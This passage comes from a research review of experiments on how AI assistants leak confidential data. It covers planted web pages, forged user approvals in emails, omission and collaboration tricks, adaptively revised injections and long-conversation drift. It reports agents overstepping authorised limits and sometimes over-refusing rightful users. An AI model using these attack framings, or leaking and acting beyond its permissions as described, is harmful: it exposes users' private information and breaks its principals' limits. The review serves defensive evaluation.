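GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often mistook the planted instructions for a necessary part of the task and carried them out too. Wang saw the same in compromised runs, where the agent sent the proper report to the supervisor and then a second message to the attacker. Checking for a drop in useful work is therefore a poor way to detect these attacks, and a user who receives a good summary has no reason to suspect one.

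Half-finished attacks also complicate the scoring here. In INFUSE, a language model judged each run, and separate code looked for traces of the attack, such as a file sent out. In about 8% of runs, the judge reported a compromise but the code found no trace. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements between the two methods. Where only the judge reported a compromise, the most common explanation was that the agent had begun to pursue the attacker's goal without completing it. For leaks, it is easy to tell from outside the agent whether the attack was completed. *Silent Egress* (2026) used a server that recorded every request carrying the secret, which showed whether data got out, regardless of the model's reply. Its agent ran on a small, seven-billion-parameter model and had the secret in plain view, so it was a much easier target than a commercial assistant.

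The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues reran combinations of model, task and attack that had led to a compromise, this time in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some of this drop would probably appear in any rerun, because they had chosen combinations that had already worked once. Still, the drop is a reason not to apply a laboratory success rate directly to a product that runs the same model.

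### Why a low rate on a fixed list is no upper limit

According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published success rates still come from a fixed set of planted texts. Such a rate is an average over texts written before the test, but an attacker needs only one text that works, and it may not be in the set. *The Framing Gap* (2026) states that its own rates depend on the wordings its testers chose, and that fixed-wording tests in general have this problem.

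*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that revising injections in response to the agent can make a large difference. It ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original injections and then with versions that an attacking program revised over as many as 64 attempts per task.

| Agent's model | Original injections | After revision | After revision, goals that change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|
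| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5 looks about four times as safe as Sonnet 5 against the fixed list of original injections, but it is about twice as vulnerable after the injections are revised. Someone choosing a model for the bakery by the first column would therefore have picked the more vulnerable one. Part of the increase in successful attacks after revision comes from having more attempts. The last column may be the most relevant to the bakery, because sending an email changes something in an application, while giving the owner a distorted answer does not. However, these attacks had many kinds of goals, so their rates are not leak rates.

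Revising an attack does not always help so much. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that, across 80 AgentDojo scenarios, a ready-made attack succeeded in two and an adaptive attacker with a budget of 25 queries succeeded in six (7.5%). How far to trust such a figure depends on how hard the attacker tried.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence for the same reason. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with a program that improves its attacks by learning from those that succeed. Against most combinations of model and defence, none of its attacks earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper draws no conclusion about robustness from this and limits its claims to fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the adaptive search sometimes did worse than the plain injections it started from, and the paper points out that a real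 attacker could use whichever worked better. An attacker with more time, or a better view of how the agent responds, might do better than both.

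## Experiments on requests framed as legitimate

An attacker can reword a demand until it works, or make the disclosure look like an ordinary part of the assistant's job. To measure how much the second approach helps, an experiment has to change how the request looks and keep everything else the same, including the secret and where the attacker's text appears.

### One secret and many wordings

*The Framing Gap*, by Rahman and Kim, comes close to this. Their agent has to summarise a web page. Its context also contains a canary secret made to look like an access token, and a rule that the token may go to one trusted address and nowhere else, not even to the user. The attacker controls only the text of the page. After reading it, the agent takes one action, either sending data to an address or finishing with a reply. The dummy tools only record what the agent tries to do, so nothing leaves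 the computer.

Each trial pairs a poisoned page with a clean one. The attack counts as successful only if the agent leaks the token after reading the poisoned page but not after reading the clean one.

Rahman and Kim began with ten kinds of overt attack, such as a direct order, an order hidden from human readers and an appeal to urgency. GPT-4o leaked in none of 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o-mini leaked in 10% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%, so more capable models seemed safe from overt attacks.

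Then they kept the goal and changed the token's role in the page. In some versions, the token was a technical value supposedly needed for a routine step. In others, the attacker's address resembled the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked in all 20 trials with two of these seven wordings, in none with two others, and in 10% to 70% of trials with the remaining three. In one run, the agent described the attacker's server as trusted in its note on the action.

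Five of the six models leaked far more often in response to the disguised requests than to the overt ones. The sixth, Mistral 7B, leaked in about a quarter of trials either way. The disguises that worked also differed between models, and one wording that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o-mini.

### What the confidentiality rule contributed

Rahman and Kim tested whether the disguise makes the model disobey its confidentiality rule. They used an ablation, which means removing one component to see what it contributes. They deleted the rule and ran the attacks on GPT-4o again.

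| | Overt attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 0% | 31.9% |
| Without the rule | 0% | 38.1% |

The six-point difference is too small to mean much, because two runs of an identical set-up, both with the rule, differed by more than that. They produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials each, or 31.9% and 40%.

So the rule did very little against either kind of attack. GPT-4o ignored the overt demands even when no rule forbade complying, presumably because they were irrelevant to summarising a page. It followed the disguised ones because they read like part of that task. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model was mistaking data for instructions, and that there was no refusal for the disguise to overcome.

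This matters to anyone who tests an assistant by asking it bluntly for a secret. If the bakery's owner did so and the assistant declined, she would naturally credit her instruction to keep the price confidential, but the assistant might have declined without it. However, the ablation concerns only one fairly narrow rule. In the same kind of trial, a broader rule against sharing the token in any form brought the leaks to zero, so GPT-4o could apply a rule that plainly covered these requests.

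### How much depends on the wording

Rahman and Kim rewrote each of their two most effective pages five times and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. Both original pages had a leak rate of 100%. Leak rates for the rewrites ranged from 0% to 100% for one page, with a mean of 52%, and from 0% to 70% for the other, with a mean of 14%. A single percentage for a type of framing can therefore be very misleading.

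For the first page, a rewrite picked at random had a 52% chance of causing a leak, and the chance that at least one of three would do so was 96%. But all the rewrites were based on a page that already worked, so these figures don't apply to an attacker who starts without one.

Rahman and Kim found it much harder to cause leaks with pages written from scratch. They wrote thirteen, each with a new pretext for including the token, and expected a pretext to work if the token was the natural thing to supply. None of the pages caused a leak in 130 trials, and where they looked more closely, the agent had made no outgoing call. When they moved some of the same pretexts into a page that already worked, the token leaked in 10 of 40 trials. Pretexts that called the token a credential failed both in the new pages and in the page that already worked.

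That last result suggests that GPT-4o reacted more to words on the page that it associated with secrets than to the rule it had been given. The result is consistent with the bank experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, in which models protected passwords much better than account balances.

Rahman and Kim hoped to find a rule that predicts which pretexts work, but report that they did not find one. Their thirteen failures show that inventing a working pretext by hand can be difficult, but Rahman and Kim did not try an automated search.

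All these results, including the ablation, come from one scenario with one task, one secret and one decision. A real agent takes many steps, which gives it more chances to detect the problem and more chances to leak. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in use at the end of 2026. Rahman and Kim also tried four disguised pages on the ChatGPT product with a made-up secret, and it did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else was responsible.

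The same contrast appears when the attacker talks to the model directly. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Automated Framework to Evaluate and Harden LLM System Instructions against Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing made-up keys and internal policies. They kept the 46 that none of their four models would reveal on a direct request, then asked for the same text as if the task were to format it. When asked for a structured data format, the models disclosed protected content in more than 70% of cases. Requests for a simple cipher, which change the characters but leave the task looking much the same, worked less often. This supports the idea that disclosure depends on what the task appears to be.

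The starting rate in that experiment was zero partly because Sahu and colleagues had discarded every system prompt that leaked on a direct request. Their judge also counted fragments and paraphrases as leaks, so some disclosures may have been minor. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

### An outsider with something to offer

A bidder who wants the bakery's lowest price may simply be pleasant and useful to the assistant and ask for it, without planting anything in a web page. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) simulates encounters of this kind. An assistant with access to its user's mail, calendar, medical history and finances plans a trip, buys insurance or looks for a house. It deals with an outside agent, also a language model, that represents a service provider. The outside agent has a catalogue of real options to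 offer, but during the conversation it also asks for a piece of private information and gives a reason that sounds relevant.

The test has 611 such requests across 12 invented users. GPT-5 judged the assistant's messages by comparing them with passages the assistant should not have shared. The travel test covered seven models.

| Model | Requests that led to a leak | Share of the plan completed |
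|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

Across all three settings, GPT-5 leaked in 84.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 72.9%. Gomaa and colleagues see a tension between usefulness and privacy, since the models that planned best tended to leak most. But the pattern is loose: on the travel task, o3-mini leaked about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and completed much less of the plan. Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much as GPT-5 and leaked far less often, so a good plan evidently does not require leaking as often as GPT-5 did.

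Three kinds of requested information counted as leaks if shared. Some had nothing to do with the task, such as a user's employer when the task was to plan a holiday. Some was on topic but unnecessary. The rest was useful to the provider, but only in general terms. Gomaa and colleagues broke down the results for Claude Sonnet 4 in two of the settings.

| Information requested | Leaked, insurance | Leaked, house purchase |
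|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | 57.7% | 71.7% |
| Related but unnecessary | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| Useful in general terms only | 94.1% | 90.9% |

In one conversation about a holiday, the outsider asked about recent purchases of outdoor equipment, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant gave dates, prices and shop names, when confirming that the user owned the equipment would have been enough. Mistakes like this are matters of degree, and reasonable people might disagree about a few of them. In the bakery example, a bidder may fairly ask how long the lease runs, and attaching the whole lease would be excessive but not absurd. However, the assistant also gave away unrelated information in more than half of cases, which was clearly a mistake.

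Health information leaked in 96.2% of the insurance cases and 50.0% of the house-purchase cases, though the second figure has a wide margin of error because there were few such cases. This pattern would make sense if what the model discloses depends on whether a topic fits the conversation, not on whether the other party needs the details.

Gomaa and colleagues read seven successful attacks closely. In the conversations about private information, the outsider usually gave useful advice first, asked for the information in the second or third turn and appealed to a supposed standard procedure. The assistant did not challenge these claims. The researchers offer these examples as illustration and do not claim that the tactics caused the leaks.

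That caution is right, because *ConVerse* does not report a matched condition in which the same outsider makes the same request without giving a reason. Its figures therefore show how often assistants give information away in a plausible conversation, but not how much of this is due to the pretext rather than a general readiness to answer. The assistants also had no trusted source for checking claims.

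A comparison by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows why such a control is important. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in one clause, and only one of them falsely claims that the assistant already has permission to reply. The user has asked only for a summary, so the assistant should send nothing. Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and in 49.8% without it. Most of these failures had little to do with the claim and came from the model's general tendency to reply when it shouldn't.

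In *ConVerse*, outsiders also tried to push the assistant into harmful actions, such as cancelling an insurance policy or buying extras that the user did not want. Across all three settings, these attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 10.7% of cases, while attempts to extract private information succeeded in 72.9%. For GPT-5, the figures were 60.4% and 84.7%. The two sets of attacks differ in many ways, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Still, it is plausible that a model treats cancelling a policy as a decision but answering a question as just part of the conversation.

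### Disclosures that do not look like answers

The outsiders in *ConVerse* ask for information and give a reason. Shim and colleagues tested attacks in which the assistant may not detect that it is being asked for information. The assistants they tested had to follow the strict written rules on identity and consent described earlier. In the main experiment, they ran 105 scenarios three times each on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. In one scenario, an assistant has access to a man's psychiatric diagnosis, and his former wife wants to learn it.

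The rules worked well against people who lied about consent. An earlier attack, in which the requester impersonates the man and grants herself permission, obtained 1.9% of the protected items. Another attack from the same work obtained 3.0%. The three new attacks obtained far more.

| Type of disguise | Protected items leaked |
|---|---|
| Collaboration: the assistant contributes to a shared document | 52.2% |
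| Omission: the assistant removes false entries from a list and leaves the true ones | 75.6% |
| Separated channels: the request and the disclosure travel by different routes | 43.8% |

In the first of these, the assistant treats the exchange as its part of a joint task. It does not apply the rules, because a request for information triggers them and the model does not classify the exchange as one.

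Omission leaks a secret without the assistant writing anything confidential. The assistant removes the false statements from a list that mixes true and false ones, so whatever remains must be true. In the bakery example, the list might contain several possible prices. The right answer must already be on the list, so the attack can confirm a guess but cannot discover an unexpected secret. This limitation matters when the secret is a long password but hardly matters when it is one of a few common diagnoses.

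In the separated-channels disguise, one message asks only for a harmless acknowledgement, while the details go into a separate document. Shim and colleagues think this disguise was the least effective because the assistant has to go along with two steps instead of one.

With an earlier, looser version of the written rules, leak rates were lower for all three disguises, at 31.8%, 54.7% and 13.3%. The stricter version came from a search that improved the rules against particular attacks, which did not include these disguises. The improvement against open requests evidently did not carry over to them.

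Shim and colleagues repeated only the collaboration attack on other models, and it obtained 59.2% of items from GPT-4.1-mini and 61.9% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also ran a small test, with a different defence, on real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data. In that test, the omission attack obtained 34.7% of items. This shows that the attack does not depend on simulated software, but the test is too small to give a reliable rate for live services.

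### Permission that somebody made up

Lies about consent failed against those written rules, but better ones succeeded against another assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 150 of their email scenarios, in which the user wants a summary and has not authorised any reply. Ready-made emails that claimed permission got it to send a reply in 0.67% of cases (one in 150). When a second copy of the same model wrote the emails, the rate rose to 96.7%.

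The attacking model could read the target's system prompt, and a judge told it after each attempt what had gone wrong. It could make up to 15 attempts in each of three separate streams. Repetition explains only part of the rise, however, because the first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. Most of the gain came from changing how the emails presented the user's approval. In the ready-made emails, the sender said that the user had approved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this as an outsider's claim. The new emails usually contained a forged approval that seemed to come directly from the user, and Claude took it for the user's own instruction.

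Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then sent the best of these emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other models. The success rate was 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. These models are much newer than those in *The Framing Gap*, so the weakness is not confined to models from 2024.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about leaks. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the assistant sent an email that nobody had authorised, whether or not the email contained a secret. The assistant also had instructions to send any email it judged appropriate without first asking the user, which removed the easiest way to expose a forged approval.

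False claims of permission also worked better than persuasion alone. In one variant of the experiment, the attacking model was supposed to argue only that a reply would serve the user's interests, without inventing any approval. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate on GPT-5.2 reached 79.0%, but the attacker sometimes broke the restriction and claimed approval, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as exploratory rather than as a measurement.

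### Permission that spreads

An assistant can overstep even when nobody lies to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an email from an outside contact and asks for two things. One is an internal task that the user has authorised, such as updating a record. The other is a message to the outside contact that the user has not approved, such as one telling a recruiter what somebody earns. The assistant has to work out from the email addresses who belongs to the organisation.

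| Model | Unapproved message sent, no stated limit | Unapproved message sent, limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

In the first column, the user said what the assistant could do but did not mention messages to outsiders. In the second, the user also said that such messages needed approval. All the models nearly always completed the authorised job.

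Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian interpret the first column as a failure to keep two flows of information apart, so that the model treats permission for one as permission for the other. Some of these cases can be read more charitably, since someone who delegates work in general terms often does want the assistant to deal with the whole email, and a new human employee might have assumed the same. The second column is harder to excuse, because GPT-5.2 ignored a clear limit in 12 of 100 scenarios. Here too, the experiment counts unauthorised messages, whether or not they reveal anything.

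In the bakery example, the equivalent would be an accountant who forwards a bidder's letter and asks the assistant to file it and answer the bidder's questions. The accountant is trustworthy and filing the letter is fine, but that doesn't mean the assistant is authorised to answer the questions.

### A permission the model can check

In most of these experiments, the assistant has no sure way to tell real permission from false. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests a case where it does. In its test, PasswordEval, the system prompt contains a secret, a password and the instruction to reveal the secret only to a user who supplies the password, so the model only has to compare what the user supplies with the password in its prompt.

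The test has 500 scenarios, each with one request that includes the right password and one that does not, so it measures both leaking the secret to someone unauthorized and refusing someone entitled to it. The researchers then repeated the requests inside a fixed template that presents the exchange as hypothetical, educational and fictional, and includes the claim that no password is needed. In the table, "withheld" is the share of requests without the password in which the model revealed neither the secret nor the password, and "released" is the share of requests with the password in which it gave out the secret.

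| Model | Withheld, plain | Released, plain | Withheld, template | Released, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 15.0% | 90.0% |

With plain requests, the commercial models almost never leaked, and their errors were refusals of people who had the password. With the template, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in about 60% of cases. GPT-4o never leaked, but it also refused most users with the right password, apparently because it treated anything written in that style as suspect. GPT-4o would get a perfect score on a test that counts only leaks, but the bakery owner might object if her accountant could no longer get the figure he needs.

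o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all unauthorized users and still served authorized ones, so a model can resist at least this fixed template and remain useful. Sam and colleagues also tested prompts revised by an automated method, and o3 still withheld the secret in 99.8% of cases. However, they developed those prompts against a small Llama model and reused them on the others, so o3 did not face an attack tailored to it.

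Two details of the method affect the numbers. The scoring counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a paraphrased leak and treated a paraphrased correct answer as a refusal. The models also saw examples of the right behaviour before each request, and an operator's system prompt may not contain such examples.

PasswordEval also found leaks in the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. When users without the password asked plainly, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed anything in its reply, but the summaries of its reasoning that Google supplies to developers contained the password in 69.2% of cases and the secret in 30.8%. For Qwen3 14B, whose full reasoning can be inspected, the figures were 91.6% and 61.6%. The models tend to write the password down when deciding whether the user has given the right one. This does no harm if only the operator sees the reasoning,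 but if a chat window displays reasoning that contains the secret, the user would see it even when the reply refuses to reveal it.

### Where the studies agree

Four separate teams found that models that protected information or declined to act when the approach was crude often complied when the approach changed. Rahman and Kim saw this with planted pages, Sahu and colleagues with direct requests for a system prompt, Shim and colleagues with shared documents, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian with emails. These settings differ enough that a quirk of one laboratory's software can't explain the agreement. A model's refusal of a blunt request is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a request that looks like work. Sam and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open models, but in their test the fixed template made GPT-4o refuse most rightful users and did not change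 the results for o3.

Invented permission obtained 1.9% of protected items in one experiment and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios in another. The written rules that Shim and colleagues tested told the assistant to wait for an answer from the person's own account, whereas the email assistant had to decide by itself. This probably explains much of the difference, but the models, the attackers' resources and the definitions of success also differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

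*The Framing Gap* isolates the effect of wording better than any of the other experiments, but it tests only one scenario, with old models. The other experiments range in size from 46 system prompts to 4,200 pairs of emails. They are somewhat less varied than one would expect from their size, because language models wrote many of the scenarios, and scenarios by the same writer tend to resemble one another. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the users, tasks and attacks in *ConVerse*, and the researchers revised and checked them. GPT-4o generated all 500 scenarios in PasswordEval.

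## Experiments on long conversations and accumulated context

In the bakery example, the assistant revealed the lowest price after sixty friendly messages with a bidder. Researchers use "drift" for several things that could explain this. The confidentiality rule may have had less effect as more text followed it. The bidder's requests may have steered the assistant, which could happen in six messages as easily as in sixty. Or the assistant may not have changed, and the price was still in its context when the subject came up. The operator needs to know which of these happened, because repeating the rule helps only if its effect has weakened, and doesn't remove the price from the context.

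### Rules that lose force as the text grows

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests 12 models in 4,416 trials to see how well they keep simple rules as a conversation grows. In each trial, the model helps a software team find out why a simulated web application failed. It reads a policy document with eight rules in the second turn, then works through logs and files. From the sixth turn on, the user only asks it to continue. Finally, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, the user asks for a detailed report on the failure, and software checks the report against the rules by matching text.

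Three rules require something in every reply, such as the incident's reference number, and the other five forbid something, such as bullet points or the first person. Gamage used these formatting rules as stand-ins for confidentiality rules because software can check them without judgement and safety training does not cover them. The table gives the percentage of reports that followed a rule, based on about 30 trials per figure.

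| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3, no first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral Large 3, include the reference number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
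| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5, end with a set tag | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral kept the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it never left out the reference number. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, and warns that an operator who only checks for required items would notice nothing wrong. The warning is sound for Mistral, but the data don't support the conclusion as a general law. Mistral hardly ever broke another prohibition, the rule against the first person, and Qwen often left out the required closing tag from the start. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell and then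 partly recovered. Gemma showed almost no decay, with two slips in 363 trials, for unknown reasons.

For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial, even at turn 5, so its rate could not rise. Llama 3.3 70B broke at least one in 3% of reports at turn 5 and 47% at turn 25.

A rule against bullet points and a rule against revealing the price both forbid something the model might otherwise do, and both depend on text the model read much earlier. But a long technical report invites bullet points in nearly every paragraph, so the model has to suppress the habit repeatedly, while the price is at risk only when a bidder's messages come close to it. Training also makes models careful with some kinds of secrets, as the bank experiment showed for passwords. Both differences suggest that confidentiality rules might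 last longer than formatting rules. However, a single lapse reveals the price permanently, which does far more harm than one stray bullet point. Gamage identifies a direct test of confidentiality rules as the next experiment.

### Why a rule might fade

When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the new one. Gamage suspects that a rule loses influence because the model's attention is divided among more and more text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that suggests the same explanation, including a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which instructions weakened significantly within eight rounds of conversation.

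The model may also be copying its own earlier replies. Each reply that contains the reference number gives the next one an example to follow. A reply without bullet points gives no comparable example, and a reply with them makes another lapse more likely. Gamage considers dilution of attention the main cause but had no access to the models' attention weights, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

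Context length alone does not seem to explain the rule-breaking. In a second set of trials, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools, with no hostile instructions, and most models broke rules more often. A third set, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, replaced the tool descriptions with neutral descriptions of similar length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini and none in Llama, so the content of the extra text mattered more than its length. This fits poorly with Gamage's finding that failures rose with the number of tokens across the whole study. The control covered only two models, neither of which is in the table above.

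### A turn limit for a fading rule

To turn such curves into advice, Gamage defines the safe turn depth as the turn at which a model's compliance with a rule drops to 50%. Since the experiment tested only six depths, the drop usually falls between two of them, and Gamage draws a straight line from one to the other:

safe turn depth = t₁ + (C₁ − 0.5) / (C₁ − C₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with compliance above one half, t₂ is the next tested turn, and C₁ and C₂ are the compliance rates at those turns. Mistral followed the rule against bullet points in 53.3% of trials at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13. The line between these two rates reaches 50% after falling 3.3 of the 16.7 percentage points, which is a fifth of the way. A fifth of three turns is 0.6, so the safe turn depth is 10.6.

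The estimate is less precise than its decimal suggests, because the 95% confidence interval runs from turn 5.0 to turn 16.7. "Safe" is also too strong a word for a depth at which the model breaks the rule half the time. An operator with a secret to protect would want to know the depth at which the model lapses perhaps once in a thousand times, and 30 trials per depth are too few to find it.

Qwen's published safe turn depth of 7.1 is also inconsistent with the definition of the measure. Safe turn depth is defined using the trials with added tool descriptions, but in those trials Qwen kept the rule only 10% of the time at turn 5, so it had no safe depth. The published value matches the trials without the added descriptions, in which compliance fell from 60% at turn 5 to 37% at turn 10. It could easily mislead a team that registers many tools with its agent.

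### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that a model's behaviour moved a certain distance from its instructions and then stayed there. If the instructions had kept losing force, the behaviour should have moved further from them with every turn.

They compared each test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation along with the original goal. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the test model's probabilities, q, are from the reference model's, p:

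D = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. D is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token, and it grows as the test model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. For example, if only two tokens are possible and the reference model gives each 50%, D is about 0.37 when the test model gives them 90% and 10%, and about 0.64 when it gives them 99% and 1%.

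In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules on length, tone and layout while the user's requests pulled harder and harder against those rules for eight turns. In another, they played the customers of a shop or an airline. The test models were fairly small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B. In both tasks, D went up and down but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues described this with a simple equation for the change from one turn to the next:

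change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, so it settles around that value. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, so −a/b was about 20.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards its goal, but chance alone would also make b negative. If D varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would be about −1. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was −1.05. The equation therefore supports the claim that D did not rise steadily over eight turns, but it gives little reason to believe that a restoring force would keep the model near its goal over eighty turns.

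D is also a poor measure of leaks. A small model differs from GPT-4.1 in style from the first turn, and D counts a different adjective as well as a disclosed secret. If both models drifted in the same direction, D would not show it. Neither task involved secrets, and the rewriting task stopped at the eighth turn, while Mistral's compliance in Gamage's experiment was still falling at the twenty-fifth. Both sets of results can therefore be right.

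Even if the levelling off is real, it does not make a long conversation safe. If the assistant does not drift at all and has a constant, independent 1% chance of revealing the price in each reply, the chance that it does so at least once in sixty replies is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

### Conversations that steer the model

Keeping the number of turns fixed while varying what the user says can show whether length or content changes a model's behaviour. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) does this with research proposals. The model receives a brief with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget, and a few forbidden moves. In some runs, the model gives a single answer. Others last six turns, in which the user either says only "Continue" or presses for more, such as a more novel idea or one more component. Seven models produced 2,116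 usable runs, and another model scored each final proposal from 0 to 4, where 4 means that it met every constraint.

After six turns, the proposals scored about a third of a point lower when the user had pressed for more than when the user had only said "Continue". Kruthof also had runs from two of the models scored turn by turn, and the timing supports this result. With Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of proposals that stretched or broke some constraint rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, right after the first pressing request, and reached 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4 never went above 21.1%. Neither model showed such a jump when the user only said "Continue". Most of Gemini Flash-Lite's increase came by the second turn, so accumulated text can't explain it.

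Forgetting can't explain it either. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the brief. The models did this almost perfectly, and the few failures disappeared once the models had enough room to finish their answers. Yet many of the same runs ended in a proposal that stretched or broke a constraint the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of pressed runs for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% across models.

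According to the Opus judge, nine in ten of the offending proposals counted in these rates stretched a constraint without plainly violating it. Human raters, blind to model and condition, found outright violations in 7.7% of single answers and 36.6% of proposals written under pressure. Violations therefore did rise under pressure, but by less than the headline rates suggest.

Kruthof's results are also evidence against a general decay of prohibitions. The models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint, in 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. A language model sorted the constraints into types, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, a request for more novelty is probably less likely to make a model break "do not use animal subjects" than exceed a budget, because adding things costs money. How strongly later requests conflict with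 a rule seems to matter more than the rule's grammatical form.

The users in these runs were asking for ordinary improvements, not trying to extract a secret. In the bakery, the nearest equivalent would be a bidder who keeps asking for a slightly fuller answer for the bank. Attackers who choose their pretexts deliberately, like those in the previous section, can presumably get a model to reveal more. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) repeated the same harmful request over many turns and found that a safe first answer did not guarantee safe later ones. It does not attribute this to length alone, since the model was also under constant pressure to comply. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A buyer who consults only the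 single-prompt ranking may therefore choose a poor model for long conversations.

The effect of a conversation's length can also depend on its content. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) put yes-or-no questions to three models in conversations of different lengths. Phi-4 became more accurate as the conversation grew. Another model became less accurate and less likely to say that it didn't know, but only when the conversation contained misleading statements. A test with only harmless small talk would have missed this weakness, as would a short test with misleading statements.

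### Refusals that give the secret away

A bidder who keeps asking gets many refusals, and a refusal can contain the secret. For example, the assistant might write that it is not allowed to confirm that the owner would accept 400,000 euros.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) measured how often something like this happens. It ran 895 trials of an adversarial task designed to extract a protected value that the model already had in context. The final answer contained the value in 52 trials, or about 6%. The model complied with the request in 25 of these and quoted the value while declining in the other 27, so a tester who counted refusals would have recorded more than half of the leaks as successes for the defence. Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine configurations, and three configurations never leaked, so this is a fault of particular set-ups rather than of every model.

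A refusal can also reveal information without quoting anything. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a small check on three models that each held a secret code. Two of them, but not Gemini 3.8 Flash, reacted differently to a harmless request when it happened to contain part of the code. The other party can therefore learn from a refusal by either of those two models that a guess is partly right. Some of the refusals also mentioned that a secret existed.

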